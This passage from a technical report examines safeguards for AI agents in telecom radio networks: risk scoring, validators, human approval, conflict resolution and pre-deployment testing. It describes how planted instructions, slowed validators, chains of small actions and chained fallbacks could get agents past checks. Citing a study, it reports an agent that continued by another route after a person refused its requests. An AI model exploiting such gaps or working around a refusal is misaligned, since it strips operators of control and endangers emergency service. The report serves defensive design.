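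The second and third rows create a problem for the stadium. If a planted instruction leads the load agent to lower the priority of emergency video, only one validator checks the change. Restoring the priority then counts as a contradictory change, which adds 3 points and requires three votes, so the repair is checked more strictly than the original mistake. An ordinary timer that restores the old setting would avoid this problem, because the framework checks only the decisions of AI agents.

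### Weak points in the checks

The framework counts reading data as low risk, whatever the other scores. That makes sense for the network's stability, since reading changes nothing, but it means only the agent's permissions protect subscribers' locations and stored passwords.

At the Medium level, if nobody has written a safe range for a setting, the program allows the change and adds a note to the log. The last row of the table shows how this default can combine with another. When the program can't find a target in the data model, it treats the action as a simple configuration change, which scores only 1. The total of 7 leads to a check against limits, which probably don't exist for an unknown setting. The program can therefore allow an action that the operator knows little about, with only a note in the log.

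The paper is also inconsistent about missing validators. In one passage, Sharma requires the system to escalate every High or Critical action to the operator when no validators are available. In another, a High action falls back to the Medium check if there are too few sufficiently different validators. A Critical action falls back to a single validator if too few answer in time, although the program blocks it if none answers. An implementer who followed the weaker passages could chain these fallbacks, and a decision that should have needed three votes might pass after only a check against a limit nobody had written.

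Edge sites are likely to have this problem, because a broken cable can cut the agent off from validators in a central data centre. An attacker could also weaken the check by slowing the validators down. The operator should state in the contract that a dangerous action waits when its validators are missing. The operator should also approve in advance the few actions that restore emergency service, so the rule doesn't block a repair.

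Adding validators helps less if they share a source of error. Suppose each validator wrongly approves one dangerous action in ten. If their errors are independent, at least two of three will wrongly approve about 2.8% of dangerous actions, and all three only 0.1%. If all three use the same outdated coverage map, they may make the same mistakes, and the rate could stay close to 10%. Sharma requires validators to differ in their model architecture, training data or method, but they may still rely on the same live data. *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks* (2025) describes a useful alternative, in which a verifier compares the effects a model predicts with baselines the verifier obtains independently.

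The program also assesses each decision separately. An agent that puts twenty different cells to sleep, one after another, makes twenty decisions, each with a scope of 1. The pattern score does not rise, because the program counts an agent's repeated changes only when they affect the same setting on the same target. A limit on the number of sleeping cells in each area would catch this, but Sharma places such constraints in the Medium check and does not say that they also apply at the higher levels. An operator should apply them to every change.

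Researchers outside telecoms have studied sequences of actions. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes Pro2Guard, a tool that models an agent's behaviour as a chain of states and estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe one. Software can use this estimate to intervene before the agent breaks a rule. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the tool's model of the agent, which may fall if an update changes how the agent behaves.

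Sharma acknowledges that the framework has not been evaluated empirically. The paper matches known threats to features of the design, but does not measure delay, safe actions blocked or dangerous actions missed. Sharma recommends running the program in logging-only mode first, because small changes in the weights can move decisions from one level to another. During that period, an operator could count how many real decisions score within one point of a threshold.

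### The reduced version for fast control

The near-real-time RIC has less than a second to act, so Sharma proposes a smaller version of the framework for it. The controller checks each action against a list of limits stored on site, without calling validators. It checks for suspicious patterns only after carrying out the action, so this check can alert the operator but cannot prevent the first harm.

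This version lacks most of the safeguards that would have protected the valley cell. No validator checks whether anything else provides emergency coverage. If the local list allows the agent to put cells to sleep, and nobody has entered an exception for this one, the controller carries out the sleep command. Sharma calls the smaller version a deliberate trade of safety coverage for speed.

The reduced version is stricter about actions that match no entry on the local list. The controller sends them to the non-real-time RIC for the full check, whereas the full version lets a setting without limits pass. An operator would do well to use the stricter rule in both versions. Sharma's design sends these cases over the A1 interface but does not define the messages, so the operator and vendor would have to agree on them. They would also have to decide what the controller does while it waits for a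 reply, or if the link is down. Keeping the current setting is usually safest.

Many dangerous actions don't need a fast decision. A cell that has been idle for ten minutes can stay on for another thirty seconds while validators check a proposal to put it to sleep. *Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called A1GENT, whose applications steer users between cells over the fast E2 interface but send requests to sleep or wake cells through O1, the slower management interface. An operator can run the full check on the slower path and allow only small, bounded adjustments on the fast one.

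### When a person has to approve

At most operators' current autonomy levels, people still approve many of the changes that AI recommends. Approval can work well when there is time to think, requests are rare and the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. For example, an engineer who remembers that one of a valley's two masts is down for repairs could preserve emergency service there in a few seconds by refusing to let the agent shut down the other.

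*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation* (2026) describes a telecom design in which a language model analyses the network, requests more evidence if necessary, then presents its explanation and proposed action to an engineer. The model has no access to the controls. If the engineer approves, separate management software makes the change.

The approval must also apply only to the action the engineer saw. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a design for electricity control rooms that turns each approval into a single-use token for one user, session, tool and set of inputs.

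NIST's warning about people who approve requests out of habit applies here too, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests treating human attention as a limited budget. A large network can exhaust it quickly. If 1,000 sites each sent one request an hour, and each request took an engineer two minutes to check, the operator would need more than 33 engineers doing nothing else.

Most of the evidence on tired reviewers comes from general-purpose assistants. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work on people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information to decide properly, for instance by showing a command but not its effect. A telecom engineer would have the same problem with a request that read only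 "deactivate NRCellDU-12". The request should also state that the cell is the last one providing emergency service in its area.

Letting people write their own rules for an agent doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared user-written rules with two other designs. Under the user-written rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task. Users had approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. The rules produced fewer requests, but users approved a larger share of them. Network engineers have more training than typical users of an assistant and may do better, though they also work night shifts and handle several alarms at once.

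Approval can fail for other reasons too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers come to trust a system's answers, stop forming their own view of the task, and may eventually lose the skills to judge it. Attackers can exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

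An agent may also work around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. An energy agent that is not allowed to put a cell to sleep could reduce the cell's transmit power until hardly anyone can connect. The operator should therefore prohibit the outcome, such as loss of emergency coverage, and block every command that would produce it.

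To keep reviewers alert, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and audits of past decisions. It also recommends choosing reviewers who gain nothing from an approval, which would exclude a manager whose bonus depends on energy savings. Operators can also include test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse. If an engineer approves the removal of emergency coverage in a test, the operator discovers the lapse without harming anyone.

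Sending people fewer requests also helps. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software first block actions the operator never allows, then approve those on a low-risk list, and send a person only what remains. At the stadium, for example, software would block the removal of the last emergency cell in an area and approve waking a cell before a match. The low-risk list needs regular review, because an action listed by mistake would go ahead without the human approval it needed.

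### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk agents to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must suit the agent's risks, autonomy and context of use, so for some agents it may be enough for a person to watch and intervene. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric systems.

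Sharma maps Guard Rail Validation to Article 14(4) but gives three of its points the wrong letters and omits two others. The table below follows the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026.

| Point in the Act | What the overseer must be able to do | Letter in Sharma's table | What the framework provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Missing | Logs and warnings about unusual patterns |
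| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Missing | Nothing specific |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | (a) | Scores and validators' reasons |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | (b) | Automatic blocking and notices to the operator |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | (c) | "Failsafe modes", with no detailed procedure |

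An operator that copied Sharma's table into its compliance file would therefore cite the wrong points and overlook reviewers' tendency to trust the system too much. A more serious problem is that, under point (d), Sharma counts automatic blocking as the ability to override the agent, but the Act gives that ability to a person. Software can block dangerous actions without giving the duty engineer any way to reverse one it let through.

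Sharma's table also reduces the last requirement to a stop button, but the Act requires a halt in a safe state, which disconnecting the agent may not achieve. The framework's log can help an overseer understand a decision, but keeping a log does not by itself satisfy Article 14. Article 26 also requires the company using the agent to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

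### Fixed limits, risk scores and verified limits

Besides using a risk score, the operator can decide what an agent may do alone by setting fixed limits, using a statistical prediction, or verifying mathematically that an action preserves a required property. These methods lead to different decisions for the valley cell.

| Method | How it decides | Result for the valley cell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
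| Fixed limit | Compares the action with a written rule | Blocks it, if a rule protects the last emergency cell | Misses dangers nobody wrote down |
| Risk score | Adds up points and selects a check | Depends on the agent's mode and the validator | The weights are matters of judgement |
| Statistical gate | Predicts a range of likely results | May approve it, because traffic doesn't change | Cannot easily guarantee very low error rates |
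| Formally verified limit | Proves that a property still holds in a model | Blocks it, if the coverage map is right | The model may differ from the real network |

**Fixed limits** are the easiest to test, and a controller can apply them very quickly. A1GENT keeps one handover setting between −6 and +6 decibels (dB), makes the agent wait between changes and caps the number of changes in a given period. A language model may choose values inside these limits but cannot change the limits.

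In a simulation of nine cells and 20 users, A1GENT raised the lowest download speeds by 9% and 20% during a traffic surge. The simulation compared A1GENT with ordinary handover rules, so the result reflects the whole system and doesn't show how many harmful actions the limits prevented.

*VeriRAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2026) comes closer to testing the limits in isolation. Two agents propose how to divide radio capacity, and a program with fixed rules checks each proposal. The program reserves at least 25% of capacity for traffic that needs very low delay, and 40% when conditions are bad. No share may change by more than 20 percentage points in one step. If the measurements are stale or look like an attack, the program replaces the proposal with a cautious default.

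| Controller | Broken limits for low-delay traffic | Throughput (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, no agent | 2.05% | 132.25 |
| One agent | 7.30% | 133.77 |
| Two agents without the program | 1.66% | 132.75 |
| Two agents with the program | 0.40% | 130.32 |

The program cut violations by about three quarters and reduced throughput by less than 2%. That looks like a good trade-off for emergency video, although the word "eliminates" in the poster's introduction overstates the result. The two agents without the program did only slightly better than fixed shares, and the single agent did much worse. The researchers gave every controller the same sequence of conditions and calculated the results of its choices, so a bad decision could not make the next conditions harder, as it might in a real network.

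**Risk scores** can adapt to more situations, but a mistaken score can switch off the checks that would have caught an error. This happened at the Canadian operator Rogers in July 2022, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). Rogers had rated a seven-phase network upgrade as high-risk. After the earlier phases succeeded, an algorithm lowered the sixth phase's rating to low, so staff did not have to get higher approval or test the change in a laboratory.

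During that phase, staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core routers. The routers crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, emergency calling failed, and the outage lasted about 26 hours. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with a good record could earn the same misplaced confidence. Xona Partners found that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure, and this fixed limit would have worked regardless of the change's risk rating.

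**A statistical gate** predicts what an action will do and allows for error in the prediction. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTwin*, tested one with an energy-saving xApp. A digital twin predicts the measurements that would follow an action, and the gate draws a range around the prediction. It approves the action only if the whole range lies inside the operator's safe limits. After each action, the gate adjusts the width of the range, *q*:

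**new q = max(0, q + γ × (miss − α))**

Here *miss* is 1 if the real result fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, α is the error rate that the operator accepts, and γ controls the size of each adjustment. If α is 0.1, a miss widens the range nine times as much as a correct prediction narrows it. Over time, no more than about one result in ten should fall outside the range. Any unsafe action that the gate approves must also produce a miss, so unsafe approvals can't exceed that rate in the long run. The guarantee holds even if the twin predicts badly, though the gate will then refuse more actions.

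In simulation, with α set to 0.3, the gate approved only 47% of the actions that were actually safe and kept about 40% of the energy saving possible with perfect foresight. Of the actions it approved, 92.3% were safe. This rate needs to be checked separately because the guarantee covers all decisions, including refusals. On real radio equipment, the gate allowed signal reductions of up to 30 dB and refused reductions of 35 and 40 dB. The 40 dB reduction would have lowered the speed below the minimum the researchers had set, but the 35 dB reduction would just have met it.

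An error rate that is tolerable for energy saving may be far too high for emergency calls. The gate can't certify a rate below 1/(n + 1), where *n* is the number of periods of normal operation used to calibrate it. With 39 periods, the lowest certifiable rate was 2.5%. Certifying one error in 10,000 would take about 10,000 periods.

A gate with the safe limits that Zhang and colleagues used would probably approve putting the valley cell to sleep, for the same reason Sharma's first validator did. Those limits covered the load on cells and the signal quality of connected users, and an idle cell has no connected users. Zhang and colleagues also built the twin to predict no change when an already idle cell goes to sleep. The operator would have to add emergency coverage to the safe limits, including in places where nobody is currently calling.

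Other systems use machine learning in the safety check itself. *SafeSlice* (2025) trains a model to predict how unsafe an allocation would be and replaces unsafe choices with the nearest safe one. The system in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first corrects an action with written rules. If the corrected action still looks risky, the system reuses a past decision that worked in similar conditions. That could go wrong if the system puts the valley cell to sleep because doing so was safe last month, when a neighbouring mast still worked.

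**A formally verified limit** starts from a property that must always hold. For emergency coverage, the operator could divide its map into small squares and allow cell *c* to sleep only if, for every square *x* that *c* covers:

**Σ onⱼ × coverⱼ(x) ≥ 1, adding over every cell j except c**

The value onⱼ is 1 if cell *j* is working, and coverⱼ(x) is 1 if that cell can carry an emergency call from square *x*. The sum counts the other working cells that cover *x*. If every square has coverage before an action that the rule approves, every square still has coverage afterwards. Repeating this argument proves that no sequence of approved sleep commands removes emergency coverage in the model. The controller has to process the commands one at a time, because otherwise it could put two overlapping cells to sleep together, approving each command on the basis that the other cell was still working.

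The proof holds only if the coverage map and the reports of which cells are working are accurate. A new building may block a signal, or a mast may lose power just after the check. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) makes the general point that the guarantee from even a sound check covers only the rules and conditions in its model. Outdated evidence, a fault in the checker or an equipment failure can still cause harm.

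Proving more complicated properties takes much more computing. Thirty cells that can each be on or off have more than a billion possible combinations, even without counting traffic or the agent's own behaviour. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025) describes traditional formal methods as often too demanding for these networks and proposes decision trees as a lighter check for near-real-time use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, places formal verification in the non-real-time RIC and simpler safeguards in the near-real-time RIC.

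Before going live, the operator should first list the few outcomes that no agent may cause, such as removing an area's last emergency coverage. A coverage rule like the one above is simple enough to verify and should apply before any score. Fixed ranges can then limit routine settings, while scores and statistical gates help decide which remaining actions a validator or a person should check. None of the telecom evaluations took place in a live public network, so the operator still needs to measure how often its own system approves dangerous actions and refuses safe ones.

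The operator also has to confirm that each approved change took effect. In one open-source 5G system, Zhang and colleagues found that the base station software reported success for E2 control commands without changing anything. In another combination of products, a command could take effect without the sender receiving confirmation. An agent that relied on these replies might repeat a change it had already made and exceed its limit. The checking program should therefore count changes from the settings and measurements at the base station, and treat the reply only as a hint.

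## Keeping agents from working against one another

Two agents can each follow their instructions and stay within their limits, yet together harm the network. The load agent relieves busy cells by moving users to quieter neighbours, so it depends on spare capacity that the energy agent is trying to switch off. The checks described so far mostly examine one action at a time, so they can approve every action in such a conflict.

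The problem is older than language-model agents. When one vendor supplies the whole radio network, its engineers can reconcile the control programs at the design stage. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu et al., 2026) points out that this is impossible in O-RAN, where the control programs, called xApps, come from different vendors. The operator has to reconcile them instead.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

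The O-RAN Alliance divides conflicts into three classes, which Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, describe as follows.

In a **direct conflict**, two applications control the same setting. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) gives the example of a cell's transmit power, which an energy-saving xApp lowers and a coverage xApp raises.

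In an **indirect conflict**, agents control different settings that affect each other or the same measurement, and engineers can observe the connection. For example, one agent may lower a cell's power while another changes its handover offset, a correction that makes phones favour one cell over its neighbour. Both changes move the border between the cells.

An **implicit conflict** also involves different settings, but engineers cannot observe the connection. Suppose one agent makes phones wait longer before changing cells, and another trims the capacity reserved for video. Each change works well alone, but together they might freeze the video from an ambulance speeding past the stadium.

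An operator can find direct conflicts by comparing lists of the settings each agent controls. To find indirect conflicts, Brach del Prever and colleagues draw a graph with arrows from each application to its settings, and from each setting to the measurements it affects. Two applications may conflict if their arrows lead to the same measurement. A conflict is implicit if the graph is missing an arrow needed to show it, and it becomes indirect once somebody discovers the connection.

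### A cell that keeps closing and reopening

Suppose the operator lets the load agent wake cells itself, to save the time spent asking the energy agent. Cells A and B have equal capacity, and A is 60% full while B is 25% full. The energy agent puts a cell to sleep after five minutes below 30%, and the load agent wakes a neighbour after five minutes above 80%.

1. B has been below 30% for five minutes, so the energy agent puts it to sleep.
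2. B's users move to A, which is now 85% full.
3. Five minutes later, the load agent wakes B.
4. The phones nearest B return to it, the loads go back to 60% and 25%, and the cycle starts again.

Each cycle takes about ten minutes. Over a two-hour event, B would close 12 times and its users would change cells 24 times, with a chance of a broken connection each time. B would sleep for only half the event, which would also limit the energy saving.

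Both thresholds look reasonable alone. The mistake is that the energy agent considers only B's load, when it should ask whether A could carry the users of both cells:

**load of A + load of B < 80%**

Here the sum is 85%, so B should stay awake. In practice the operator would set the limit lower, perhaps at 70%, so that a small rise in traffic doesn't restart the cycle. The operator could also require a cell to stay awake for a minimum time after waking.

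### Priorities and reversals in Guard Rail Validation

Sharma's Guard Rail Validation, which scores each action before it takes effect, also includes rules for conflicts. If two waiting decisions would move the same setting in opposite directions, or start and stop the same function, the program compares them in this order:

1. **Service criticality:** emergency service comes first, then ultra-reliable service, mobile broadband and sensors.
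2. **Urgency:** a time-sensitive action, such as repairing a fault, wins.
3. **Agent trust:** the agent with the better record of reliability wins.
4. **Operator rules:** the operator's own preferences for each rApp or use decide.
5. **First submitted:** the earlier decision wins.

The winning decision goes ahead. The program delays or blocks the other one, or passes it to a person, depending on the operator's policy.

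Service criticality should come first, but it may not resolve conflicts over a single cell. When the program scores an action, it rates the service by the most critical slice on the target cell. If it rates conflicting decisions the same way, two decisions about one cell get the same rating, even when one agent is protecting emergency video and the other is saving power. If neither decision is urgent, the program falls back on the agents' records, and an energy agent with a long clean record could prevail over a newly installed load agent. The operator should instead rank each decision by the service it protects. It should also place its own rules above trust scores, which Sharma's configurable policy appears to allow.

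The program raises the score of an action that reverses a recent change to the same setting. But Sharma's algorithm keeps a separate history for each combination of agent, setting and target. In the loop above, the energy agent's history contains only closures and the load agent's only openings, so neither shows a reversal. The check on waiting decisions doesn't detect the loop either, because the two commands come five minutes apart.

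The program may detect that the energy agent is repeating itself, but this adds only 1.5 points, so an autonomous closure of an ordinary broadband cell would score 11.5 instead of 10 and still need only one validator. Keeping a single history of all agents' changes to each setting in each cell would reveal the loop. The operator should then exempt commands that restore service, because the higher score could otherwise delay reopening B while A is overloaded.

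### Different settings with the same effect

Some conflicts would escape even a shared history. Leaving aside a small safety margin, a phone stays with cell A as long as:

**signal from A + offset of A > signal from B**

All three values are in decibels. Suppose the energy agent lowers A's transmit power by 3 dB to save electricity, and the load agent separately lowers A's offset by 3 dB to move some users to B. If each agent may change its own setting by up to 4 dB, both stay within their limits. But the border between the cells shifts by 6 dB, A loses users that neither agent planned to move, and B may overload.

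Guard Rail Validation detects no conflict here, because the agents change different settings. Sharma acknowledges that the design detects only direct conflicts and leaves indirect ones to future work. The operator can close this gap by limiting the sum of the two changes to 4 dB in either direction. The operator still needs the separate limits, because if one agent lowered the power by 10 dB and the other raised the offset by 10 dB, the sum would be zero, but phones would stay connected to a cell whose signal had become very weak.

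### What conflicts cost in experiments

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested two conflicting xApps on Colosseum, a radio network emulator, with one base station and six user devices. One xApp gave the broadband slice plenty of capacity, and the other saved energy by giving it very little. The first xApp alone delivered a median throughput of about 4 megabits per second. When both ran, throughput fell by about half, yet the network used more capacity than it did under the energy-saving xApp alone. The allocation kept switching between the two policies, so neither xApp achieved its goal.

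A later table in the same paper lists a loss of about 32% for what appears to be the same pair. Even two xApps with fairly similar policies reduced users' throughput by 16%. These xApps chose a new random allocation around a fixed average every 250 ms, so the results show how conflicts cause harm but not how often commercial products would conflict.

Disagreement over a setting is sometimes harmless. In the same experiment, the low-delay slice carried so little traffic that even strongly opposed xApps barely affected its queues. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) reports a similar result from further Colosseum tests, where large conflicts over capacity did not cause proportionally large conflicts in throughput.

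An operator that blocked every conflict would therefore give up useful applications. Brach del Prever and colleagues measure how differently two xApps affect performance and compare the result with a tolerance, from 0 to 1, that the operator chooses. Their reference xApp could run beside only one of four others at a tolerance of 0.25, and beside three at 0.5. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) proposes a controller that learns which conflicts usually resolve themselves and which keep causing damage.

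*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on real radio equipment with five phones and three slices. One xApp adjusted the slices' shares of capacity, starting from about a third each. Another guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone in each slice. These guarantees could not all be met, because each exceeded its slice's starting share and together they came to 120% of the cell. In a 17-minute run, the detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts.

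Those counts are weak evidence of how common conflicts are. The researchers created the conflicts on purpose, and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so 49 is close to the most it could have logged. The classes also differ from O-RAN's, which would arguably make the 147 "direct" conflicts indirect, because a phone's guarantee and a slice's share are different settings. Slices often used more than their supposed maximum, in 39% of readings during the longer of two measurement periods. This finding is more useful to operators, since it means a detector that compares only the settings can be wrong about what the radio is doing.

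### Four ways to settle a conflict

NGMN suggests that agents can negotiate conflicts with limited impact among themselves, but that conflicts that are risky or cross network domains typically need a higher-level agent to resolve them. An edge site also has to settle conflicts when it loses contact with the centre.

| Method | What speaks for it at the edge | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
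| Central arbiter | It can compare neighbouring sites and apply one set of priorities | Decisions stop, unless the arbiter runs near the site |
| Hierarchy | A local supervisor settles local conflicts and passes up the rest | The supervisor works from old policies, and wider conflicts wait |
| Negotiation between peers | Neighbouring agents can agree without the centre | Agents may lose contact with each other too, or fail to agree |
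| Separate settings | Each setting has one owner, so agents need no messages | Nothing changes, but indirect conflicts remain |

Giving each setting to only one agent is the easiest protection and should come first. At the stadium, only the energy agent would open and close cells, and the load agent would go back to requesting changes. This prevents two agents from repeatedly reversing each other's changes to a setting, though the energy agent could still alternate between following its own rule and granting the load agent's requests.

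A single arbiter for a whole national network is probably unrealistic. Brach del Prever and colleagues argue that one algorithm could not search the possible combinations of actions and network states in real time. An arbiter for a few cells is more manageable, and Xia and colleagues built one to run on the near-real-time RIC.

In this design, each xApp submits targets, such as a minimum speed for certain users, and cannot send commands. The operator ranks the targets. The arbiter never relaxes physical limits or the operator's fixed rules. If it cannot meet every target, it minimizes the shortfall in the highest rank first, then in the next rank without making the first one worse. It also returns a "certificate" that lists the missed targets, how far each fell short and the limits that prevented a better result.

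Xia and colleagues simulated four cells and 20 users, three of whom had a guaranteed speed of 2 Mbps. They corrupted the xApps' requests to varying degrees to imitate hallucinations.

| Method | Periods that broke a physical limit | Periods that broke a speed guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the requests directly | 85–99% | 30–86% |
| Scale the requests to fit physical limits | 0% | 65–92% |
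| Arbiter | 0% | 0% |

Scaling the requests made every command physically possible but often sacrificed the protected users. The arbiter had a perfect score, but the researchers left out network conditions in which the guarantees were physically impossible. Neither of the other methods used the operator's priorities, so a simple priority rule might have closed part of the gap.

The certificates helped language models correct unrealistic targets. In simulation, an xApp using ChatGPT-5.6 missed its target in 24% of rounds when it received certificates, 79% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 99% with no feedback. For an energy xApp using Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 29%, 82% and 96%.

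The test on real radio equipment used one indoor cell, four 5G devices and rule-based xApps instead of language models. The arbiter typically took 13 ms but missed its 100 ms deadline in 10.7% of periods. In those periods, it fell back on an action it had already verified, and it broke no limits. In a simulation with six cells and 30 users, it fell back in 29% of periods. A small arbiter close to the site therefore suits the edge best, and it can keep applying the operator's last priorities if the link to the centre fails.

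Negotiation is slower. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two language-model agents divide bandwidth and edge computing through offers and counter-offers, because a single offer would favour the agent that moves first. *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (2026) describes a similar pair that uses a Gemini 3 Flash model and works at intervals of more than a second. That may be fast enough to plan capacity before a match but is too slow for the near-real-time RIC.

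*Agoran* (2025) reports that negotiation between slices used 8.3% less capacity overall than fixed allocations. The comparison doesn't show whether an arbiter would have done better. Negotiating agents need a deadline and a default outcome in case they cannot agree. If the dispute is over closing a cell, the default should be to keep it open.

### What A2A-T settles and what needs shared meanings

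A2A-T extends A2A with telecom message types for tasks, events and negotiations, so agents from different vendors can respond to a request with a counteroffer. According to TM Forum, it also ties each task to a standard telecom scenario and to terms from SID, TM Forum's common information model. TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust this is the layer that fixes it* reports that its developers have released working code and the specifications IG1453 and IG1453A.

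With the protocol alone, agents can exchange valid messages and still misunderstand each other. Suppose the load agent asks the energy agent to keep cell 114 awake while its load is above 50%. The load agent's vendor defines load as the share of allowed connections in use, while the energy agent's vendor defines it as the share of radio capacity in use. During a quiet spell in the match, thousands of phones are connected but few are sending data. The load agent measures 85% and the energy agent measures 20%, so the energy agent puts the cell to sleep, which is consistent with the request as it understood it.

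Researchers treat such mismatches as a realistic problem. *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) simulates a network with two traffic-steering xApps that have similar logic but different control semantics, to imitate incompatible vendors.

An ontology, a formal list of terms and the relations between them, can prevent some of these errors. IETF's *Semantic Interaction for IoA* (2026), an early draft and not a standard, proposes a small ontology for agents' skills, intents and tasks, and a procedure for matching terms when agents use different ones. TM Forum (2025) bases its guide IG1421A on an ontology for expressing and negotiating intents. Agents that share the term "load" can still misread each other if one vendor averages it over a second and another over fifteen minutes. The operator should therefore specify in its contracts the quantity, unit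 and averaging period of every value that agents exchange.

Agents may have conflicting goals even when they interpret each other's messages correctly. A2A-T can carry the load agent's objection to closing a cell, and a shared vocabulary can make the objection clear, but the operator still has to decide how much electricity to use for spare capacity at the stadium.

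## Testing and certifying an agent before it goes live

Limits and shared definitions determine what the stadium's agents may do, but the operator still has to find out how often they will make bad decisions. The safest way is to test an agent in stages, each closer to real service, and let it change the network only in the last two. NGMN found no detailed industry rules for admitting agents, so each operator has to set its own pass marks. The table below lists suggested pass marks for the load agent.

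| Stage | What the agent must show | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded cases | On incidents new to it, it finds the cause more often than the operator's current tools | It proposes an action the operator never allows |
| 2. Digital twin | Over many simulated matches, it meets its intent without harming emergency calls or nearby streets | It breaks a limit or keeps reversing its own changes |
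| 3. Faulty inputs | It notices bad data, then asks for help or leaves the settings alone | It obeys a planted instruction, even once |
| 4. Beside staff, without power to act | Reviewers rate its proposals at least as highly as the engineers' decisions, and it answers in time | Reviewers find a dangerous proposal |
| 5. A few live sites | Service is no worse than at similar sites without the agent | Emergency service suffers, or the agent exceeds its authority |
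| 6. Wider release | Each new group of sites does as well as the last | Failures exceed the agreed rate, or several sites fail together |

The operator should record what the agent proposes as well as what reaches the network, because an agent that proposes a dangerous command during a trial has failed even if a checking program blocks it.

An agent that fails should start again at stage 1 after it is repaired, because any repair changes the agent. The cases should be new, since a pass on the old ones might show only that the developers had corrected those particular answers.

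### Recorded cases and published benchmarks

In the first stage, the operator replays past incidents and gives the agent only the alarms, measurements and tickets that engineers had at the time. The operator has to remove the closing notes, which often state the cause. Closed tickets sometimes list the wrong repair as the fix, so two engineers should agree on the cause before a case enters the test.

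Researchers have published several benchmarks of this kind since mid-2025. *TN-AutoRCA* (2025) presents TN-RCA530, a set of problems, based on real-world data, in which an agent must trace alarms to their root cause. *CTBench* (2026) asks agents to locate faults in a realistic network with equipment from several vendors. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026) covers more than one language and tests whether an agent recognises the intent, calls the right tools and resolves the problem. The paper argues that earlier efforts mainly tested whether an agent could answer questions about telecoms.

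A vendor's score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how an agent will handle new cases if the developers used the benchmark's cases to improve it. *TN-AutoRCA*, for example, also presents an agent system designed to learn the benchmark by repeated attempts, which is a reasonable way to build a better agent but makes its score on those cases less informative. An overall score can also hide failures in one category. Basic addressing and local access settings account for only 2.34% of *CTBench*'s fault-location tasks, so an agent that failed all of them could still score above 97%. An operator whose sites often have such faults should ask for the score on that category.

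It also matters whether the vendor tested a model or an agent, because a good model can still perform badly in an agent that gives it the wrong tools. GSMA's *Scaling Telco AI from Ambition to Reality* describes an initiative that develops telecom models and benchmarks to measure them on real telecom tasks. Benchmark scores can help an operator choose which agents to test, but no public benchmark contains the stadium's maps, alarms and neighbouring agents.

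Recorded cases also cannot show what would have happened if the agent had carried out a proposed action, such as waking cell 114.

### Where a digital twin misleads

A digital twin can show approximately what happens next. NGMN lists validation on digital twins among the things operators need before they adopt agents at commercial scale. An operator can use a twin to simulate hundreds of matches, including ones with a storm at half-time, without cutting off any real callers. But every result depends on how well the twin copies the real network, and the copy can be wrong in several ways.

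The digital twin may contain the same errors as the agent. If both use the same outdated coverage map, the agent will put the wrong cell to sleep and the twin will show no loss of service.

Real equipment can also behave worse than its specification. Zhang and colleagues found false success reports in base station software, and a twin in which every command works would not prepare an agent for them.

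A digital twin can be accurate on ordinary days but unreliable in the rare conditions where accuracy matters most. Engineers usually fit it to past measurements, which may not include an event such as a mast failing during a match with a full stadium. Its predictions for such an event are extrapolations, and it usually doesn't flag them as such.

Agents that search for the best plan make these errors worse. NVIDIA describes research agents that use digital twins to propose, validate and rank alternative plans. Suppose 20 plans would all work equally well, and the twin's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The plan that ranks first will look about 9 points better than it is. This happens even if the agent doesn't exploit the twin's flaws, because the plan with the highest estimate tends to be the one whose error favors it most.

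The operator can measure a digital twin's accuracy by testing it on changes that engineers have already made. For each change, the operator sets the twin to the network's state before the change, has it predict the result and compares the prediction with what happened. The operator should report the errors separately for quiet nights and full matches. When an agent has selected a plan by searching, the operator should check that plan on a second, separately built twin or on one low-risk cell.

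### Faulty inputs and the Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone trial

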